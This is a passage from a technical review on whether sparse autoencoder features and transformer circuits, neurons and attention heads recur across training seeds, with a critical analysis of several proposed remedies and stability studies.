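Part of this gain may come from features pointing in similar directions. The stable ranks that Fel and colleagues report imply, by the usual definition, that one direction accounts for about 17% of the total squared length of the archetypal features, compared with 0.7% for the TopK features. They consider this concentration useful structure, but it also makes features easier to match by chance.

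Initialisation could also contribute to the agreement between runs. The published pseudocode starts the first feature at the first cluster centre, the second at the second, and so on, so two runs with the same centres start from identical features whatever their seeds. Starting ordinary TopK SAEs from those centres would show how much of the agreement comes from the restriction.

The method may not carry over easily to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

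### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a simple term to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|^2 + \|W_{dec}\|^2\right).$$

In the language-model tests, the decoder vectors have a fixed length, so the penalty can only shrink the encoder. Features that contribute little to the reconstruction tend to shrink to zero.

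For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, under a strict rule that required both encoder and decoder vectors to match. But with 40 active features per token, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than the increase in their share.

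Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly helps by choosing a better dictionary size. They haven't run the obvious test, which is to compare the penalised SAE with an unpenalised one that has about 1,700 features from the start.

They also tried steering, adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generated text, and checked whether the text moved towards the feature's concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid description, so they were not tested. Counting them as failures lowers the 13.0% to 8.0%.

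### Putting features in order

Ordinary training doesn't care which feature is first. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, change this by requiring the first feature to reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\|h - \hat{h}_{1:\ell}\|^2.$$

$\hat{h}_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ features, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight on that partial reconstruction. Broadly useful features should end up near the front in every run. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, weight partial reconstructions at a few group sizes and leave the features within a group interchangeable.

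On Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 features, the ordered SAE's early features were more stable than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but its average stability over all features was lower. It also reconstructed activations slightly less well, so Wang and colleagues compared training checkpoints with similar loss. Training the ordered SAE takes more compute because its loss covers so many partial reconstructions.

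### Setting how often features fire

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) divide the features into ten groups with target firing frequencies from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm checks how often each feature has fired. It lowers the bias of any feature that exceeds its target, which makes the feature harder to activate, and raises the bias of any feature that has almost stopped firing. Common and rare concepts then have separate groups of features available.

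On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 66,000 features, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity and was more consistent across three seeds. SAEs with a classic sparsity penalty were even more consistent in three of four comparisons, but they reconstructed activations less accurately. All four comparisons cover only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of features (about 200 or 33), chosen by how strongly or distinctively they fire. The results therefore don't show whether the other features recur across seeds.

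Chen and colleagues also prove that a version with a single group recovers all the true features when the data come from their statistical model. As with the spark condition, nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet the proof's assumptions.

### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, change the SAE's training text but not the SAE itself. They suspect that text unfamiliar to the model produces unreliable features, so they train the SAE on text the model generates when given only the marker that starts a document.

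With text generated by Pythia 2.8B itself, 29% of features recurred in a second run, compared with 13% to 22% with three sets of instructions and answers that differ from the model's original training data. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text did no better than two of those three sets. In all five models tested, at least one of two collections of ordinary web text produced a higher share of recurring features than the model's own text. Each comparison uses only two seeds, so small differences could be chance. The practical lesson is to avoid unsuitable text, which can be done without generating 100 million tokens.

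### Combining several SAEs

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, use the differences between runs instead of suppressing them. They combine eight SAEs in two ways. Averaging takes the mean of their reconstructions, so the combined SAE contains every feature from all eight, each at an eighth of its strength. Boosting trains the SAEs one after another, each on the error left by those before it. The baseline is a single SAE with eight times as many features. These are the results for Gemma 2-2B:

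| | Variance explained | Average best match in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| One large SAE | 94.8% | 0.27 |
| Averaging | 97.4% | 0.63 |
| Boosting | 99.5% | 0.58 |

The last column is biased towards the ensembles because Gadgil and colleagues look for each feature's best match anywhere in four other runs. Four runs of an averaged ensemble contain 32 separately trained SAEs, while four runs of the large SAE contain only four. A feature with a 5% chance of appearing in any one SAE has an 81% chance of appearing in at least one of 32, but only a 19% chance of appearing in at least one of four. An ensemble can therefore score higher because its features have more chances to match, even if its training is no more reproducible.

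Ensembles also require eight training runs and have more active features per token. Averaging doesn't always improve accuracy. On Pythia-160M, it explained 92.9% of the variance, while the large SAE explained 98.7%. Averaging also keeps duplicate features. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier by switching off 20 features, averaging did worse than the large SAE, probably because copies of those features remained.

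### Pooling the most recurrent features

Gerasimov and colleagues remove the duplicates and end up with an SAE of ordinary size. On GPT-2, their procedure works as follows:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds, each with 16,384 features.
2. Go through all their features and add each one to a pool, unless it has a similarity of 0.7 or more to a feature already in the pool.
3. Estimate how often each pooled feature recurs among the source SAEs.
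4. Build a new SAE from the 16,384 most recurrent features.
5. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens instead of the original 1 billion.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, even with a modest number of source runs. On other benchmarks, it did slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others. An SAE built from the least recurrent features reconstructed activations much less accurately.

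Pooling features from several runs can avoid a loss of accuracy because stable features contribute most of the reconstruction, and no single run finds all of them. A feature with a 60% chance of appearing in each run is missing from 40% of single SAEs, but from only about 1% of pools when five SAEs are combined. The pool can therefore replace a run's unstable features with useful ones that the run missed.

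A single training run can't do this because it provides no information about which features other runs would find, so Gerasimov and colleagues limit their claim to pooling. On the same layer of GPT-2, with the same number of features and matching rule, the more stable SAE types mostly reconstructed activations less accurately. Changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little also reduced instability, but it substantially lowered accuracy. Even the brief training at the end of the pooling procedure made some features recur less across runs, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

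Gerasimov and colleagues measure recurrence against individually trained SAEs. A more direct test would be to build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare them. Pooling discards real but rarely learned features, which could be the ones an auditor is looking for.

The other remedies can't be ranked by their published scores. Fel and colleagues report an average similarity for a vision model, Cho and colleagues report the share of features above a threshold, and Gadgil and colleagues report the best match across several runs. To rank them, a study would need to apply the remedies to the same activations, with the same number of features and the same matching rule.

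### Can every run agree on the wrong features?

Using the same seed every time makes runs agree perfectly, but it doesn't make the features more accurate. A restriction on training can also increase agreement without improving accuracy, and this is harder to notice. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on different text but with the same seed, and the average similarity of their features reached 0.8. They suspect that training had barely moved the later features from their shared random starting directions.

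The ordered loss can also be lower for the wrong features. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that it recovers the true features exactly under the spark condition, but a small example contradicts this. Let two true features be 30 degrees apart, each active alone with strength 1 in half the examples, and let the SAE use one feature at a time. An SAE with both true features has no error when the loss counts both, but when it counts only the first, the SAE reconstructs nothing for half the examples and its average error is 0.5. With equal weights, its loss is $(0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25$. An SAE that represents every example with one direction halfway between the two has an error of $\sin^2 15^\circ$, or about 0.07, in both cases. Its loss is lower, so training that minimised the loss would not return the true features, however well the runs agreed.

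The ordered SAE did do well in an artificial test with 100 true features in 80 dimensions:

| SAE type | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

In the first three rows, the runs resemble each other more than they resemble the true features. Song and colleagues had found that agreement between runs was a practical lower bound on similarity to the true features, but these rows show that the bound can fail even without an artificial restriction.

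Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on every feature is unrealistic, but they argue that claims about safety or causes need features with measured stability. That is a reasonable minimum requirement, but agreement alone isn't a good training goal, because an SAE can reach it without representing the network any better. The reverse also happens. In their own test with 160 features, each run recovered the true features well, but the runs agreed less with each other.

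An independent test of accuracy can help separate these cases. Fel and colleagues made images from four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether any single feature could be used to detect a given object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of objects in the set, so the improvement is larger than it looks. This result is evidence that the restriction does more than impose an arbitrary set of features, at least for these images.

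For language models, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends testing individual features for necessity and sufficiency, as researchers do with circuits, and checking whether a feature affects anything besides its own concept.

### Comparing groups instead of single features

If two SAEs divide the same space along different axes, forcing them to use the same axes may discard an equally valid description. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their ordered SAE. The alternative is to report the space a group of features covers. Song and colleagues list measures of this kind as future work. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Papadimitriou and colleagues in which groups of SAE features were very stable across runs.

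One standard measure takes two groups that each span $r$ dimensions and describes each by $r$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of $U$ and $V$:

$$\frac{1}{r}\|U^\top V\|^2.$$

The score is 1 if the two groups span the same space and 0 if their spaces are at right angles. Three perpendicular features and a rotated copy of them in the same three-dimensional space might have a PW-MCC of only 0.67, but they would score 1 on this measure.

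Large groups can get a high score by chance. Two random $r$-dimensional spaces inside a $d$-dimensional one have an expected score of $r/d$. For two planes in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that is about 0.003. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied spread over roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, so random spaces of that size would score about 0.6. A report on groups therefore needs to give their dimensions and the chance score.

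Groups of features are also harder to use than single features. A researcher can label one direction "French" and switch it off, but may have to describe how the meaning changes across a ten-dimensional space. Researchers also have to decide which features belong together, and a different grouping rule could change the result.

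## Does a model trained again from a new seed develop the same circuits?

Retraining a model, unlike retraining an SAE, produces a different network, so differences between the original and retrained models' circuits may be real. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuit discovery can return different, largely interchangeable circuits for a single model, so some of the difference would appear even without retraining.

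The universality hypothesis is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Much of the value of studying small models depends on it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes a 2020 essay in which Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could use across models. If the hypothesis were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

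*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same principles, but each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

### Same head, same role, same algorithm, same behaviour

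Two networks can match in some respects and not in others. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of similarity, from individual components to input-output behaviour.

The IOI task is a good example. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed it through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They compared checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and model sizes, not seeds, but the same levels apply. Here is Pythia-160M after 20 billion tokens of training, compared with the finished model after 300 billion:

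| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same head | Does the head in a given position still do the same job? | Not always. Head 6 in layer 4 was a Name Mover Head, but it abruptly stopped at about 30 billion tokens |
| Same role | Does some head do each job? | Yes. Other heads took over |
| Same algorithm | Do the jobs connect in the same way? | Yes. Heads that detect the repetition inform the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Mover Heads |
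| Same behaviour | Does the model prefer the right name? | Yes |

To check the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads at each checkpoint by their function, regardless of position, and measured how much each step mattered. For the final step, they divided the effect of disabling the heads that copy or suppress names by the effect of disabling everything that could influence the output directly. This score stayed above 70%, and the scores for the earlier steps were generally above 50%. With a score of 50%, another mechanism could also be involved, but none of the scores shifted dramatically when individual heads changed function.

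Circuits matched less closely between models of different sizes. The larger Pythia models use Duplicate Token Heads for IOI, but Pythia-160M doesn't. Heads with the same role can also have different effects in different models. Copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of words already in the prompt, lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small but of the wrong name in Pythia.

A mismatch in head numbers means very little by itself. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so nothing ties a function to a particular number. If two copies of GPT-2 small had identical circuits but the 12 heads of each layer were in a random order, a given head would have the same number in both copies with probability 1/12, and an edge between heads in different layers would match with probability 1/144. The Jaccard index for edges between heads would be close to zero, although the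 networks compute the same thing. Researchers therefore have to match heads by what they do before comparing circuits across seeds.

### Small networks that learned arithmetic

The early evidence came from networks small enough to reverse-engineer in detail. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine two elements of a group. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group, in which one shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to name that single shuffle.

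According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and outputs the answer that best fits the product. It can use different sets of matrices. The simplest contains only 1 and −1, which indicate whether a shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. Others contain larger matrices, up to 6×6.

Chughtai and colleagues examined networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. All appeared to use this algorithm, but the choice of matrices varied. In 50 runs on the five-card group, most networks learned two sets, usually the simplest one and a set of 4×4 matrices. Some learned more, and none learned the 6×6 set. They took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

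The earlier account was incomplete even though it agreed across seeds. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) contradicted it, describing a mechanism that relies on sorting shuffles of five or six cards into sets, such as all those that put the same card on top. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) combines the two accounts and adds internal structure that both had missed. The combined account holds for a large fraction of the networks tested, but many of the others don't fit it. Researchers can therefore find that an incomplete interpretation seems to work on every seed.

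Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported a difference in the algorithm itself. Their networks added numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. On an ordinary clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The two algorithms they describe both place the numbers on a circle, but use the positions differently:

- **Clock:** The network adds the angles. The numbers 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, which makes 390°, or a full turn plus 30°. The number at 30° is 1.
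- **Pizza:** The network takes the midpoint between the two positions. For 10 and 3, it lies in the direction of 15°, which is half of 30°. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

The Pizza algorithm struggles with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. A Pizza network's confidence should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values mean stronger dependence. A transformer that attends equally to every token scored 0.17, and an ordinary one scored 0.85. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

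Most of the evidence for two algorithms comes from changing the design of the network as well as the seed. It also leaves out many networks, because by a strict criterion only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles.

Later studies dispute that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one strategy, in which several groups of neurons each narrow down the answer. For example, if one group indicates that the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and another that it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, the only possible answer below 91 is 10. The networks do something similar, but each group indicates an approximate set of candidates instead of an exact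 remainder.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. This shape fits a network that adds positions, as in Pizza, but not one that adds angles, as in Clock. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

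This counts against the original account of how the Clock networks work, though Zhong and colleagues did measure a clear difference in the outputs. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. A vague enough description fits every network that gives the right answers, so anyone who claims universality needs to state what would count as a different algorithm.

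### Neurons and heads across seeds of language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The best match among thousands of neurons will look fairly good by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they got when they replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons.

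In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) counted as universal with a cutoff of 0.5 for the remaining correlation, as did 4.2% of those in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues say that no cutoff is principled, but the universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For example, one fires when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, reports that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

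Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart in a retrained model. But the two models may still use the same algorithm, because their neurons can divide the same information differently, as SAE features can.

Trott studied previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens at every size, and their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size. Their location was harder to predict, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott identified the heads only by where they attend, without testing what they contribute to the model's predictions.

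The retrained models come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection released for research on the effects of seeds. It has ten seeds, including the original, at each of five model sizes. The seed determines both the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unusual runs of the largest model, and small classifiers could extract similar linguistic information from the models' activations.

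The models' individual answers matched less well. At the end of training, chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) between models trained from different seeds was only about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. Retrained models can therefore answer the same question differently, and when they do, their internal computations must also differ.

### Attention heads in 1,210 retrained models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (ICML 2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues compared attention heads on a much larger scale. They trained 26 GPT-like model designs from scratch. Twenty-four of the designs have 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and use one of two training algorithms. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens, changing only the seed. The other two are versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained five times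 each on 9 billion tokens.

They matched the heads by their attention patterns. On a given prompt, a head's pattern is a table that records how much each token attends to itself and to every earlier token. Tables from different models are directly comparable because their rows and columns stand for the same tokens. The procedure takes one head and works as follows:

1. Compare the head's table with that of every head in the same layer of a second model, using cosine similarity.
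2. Average each comparison over 100 prompts and keep the best match.
3. Repeat this for all the other retrained models and average the results.

For head $i$ in model $m$, with $N$ models and a set of prompts $P$, the stability score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\left(A_i^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\right),$$

where $A_i^m(p)$ is the table for prompt $p$.

Middle layers were the least stable. In a design with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches came from the same layer, though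 middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score, which depends on the length of the prompt. Suppose one head always attends to the current token and another to the previous one. The first token has nothing before it, so both heads attend to that token itself, and their tables agree only in that row. Their cosine similarity is therefore 0.2 (1/5) on a five-token prompt but 0.02 (1/50) on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and some of that fall may be due to this effect of prompt length on the score.

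Prompt length can't explain the dip in the middle layers, because every layer processed the same prompts. But heads in the early and late layers resembled other heads in their own layer more than middle-layer heads did. A head that resembles others in its layer has several potential matches in another model, so a good match is easier to find. The method also lets two heads match the same head. Matching the heads one to one would show how much of the dip remains.

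Bali and colleagues tested whether the unstable heads matter by setting each head's output to zero in one model and measuring the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. In later layers, unstable heads tended to be relatively more important. The researchers describe the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy, and the lay summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* limits the finding to some deeper layers. With only eight heads in a layer, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction could easily arise by chance.

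The residual stream was much more similar across seeds than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues measured the stream's similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether the same inputs produce similar activations in both models. Rotating one model's activations doesn't change the CKA score, so the models don't have to use the same axes. The scores for heads and for the residual stream are therefore not on the same scale. Still, the result fits the PolyPythias finding that models trained from different seeds carry similar linguistic information. This similarity doesn't give researchers a stable set of parts, since even two SAEs trained on the same model's residual stream can learn different features.

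Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, made the heads more stable. Half of the designs used the training algorithm Adam, and the other half used AdamW, which includes weight decay. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer designs with MLP blocks and in all the designs without them, but only slightly in shallow designs with MLP blocks. Perplexity hardly changed, so the heads became more stable with almost no loss in the model's performance.

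Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. In designs with at least four layers, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.96 to −0.03. A correlation across a few layers is weak evidence about causes, but the comparison of Adam with AdamW is an experiment, and it supports the idea that uncontrolled weight growth contributes to the instability. Like training a model so that attribution methods agree, training with AdamW doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

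### Which level does "the circuit" for a task need?

Bali and colleagues compared heads on general text and didn't run circuit discovery, so their scores don't show whether a whole circuit recurs. Two heads can attend to the same tokens but pass on different information, and a circuit can persist when its heads change, as it did in Pythia-160M.

The PolyPythias models allow a more direct test. A researcher could find the IOI circuit in each seed, match the heads by function, and compare the overlap between seeds with the overlap between prompt samples in one seed. If the average Jaccard index were 0.56 within a seed and 0.50 between seeds, retraining would add little to the variation already caused by the choice of prompts. If it fell to 0.10 between seeds, the networks would probably use different components, and the researcher would still have to test whether those components implement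 the same algorithm.

How closely circuits must match across seeds depends on the claim. The claim that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the name is about one network, so a different result in a model trained from another seed can't refute it. But an engineer who monitors or edits that head has to find the right head again after retraining, because its number may be different.

Describing "the circuit for IOI" without naming a model is a claim about how language models in general do the task. To support it, researchers need to show that models trained from several seeds use the same algorithm, meaning that some component fills each role and the roles connect in the same way. Head numbers can differ between models, but matching behaviour is not enough, because networks can reach the same answer by different steps. Tigges and colleagues provide this kind of evidence for the main steps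 of IOI across checkpoints and sizes of Pythia, but not across seeds. Their results support describing the circuit by its roles, such as "S-Inhibition Heads steer Name Mover Heads", and listing the models in which researchers have tested that description.
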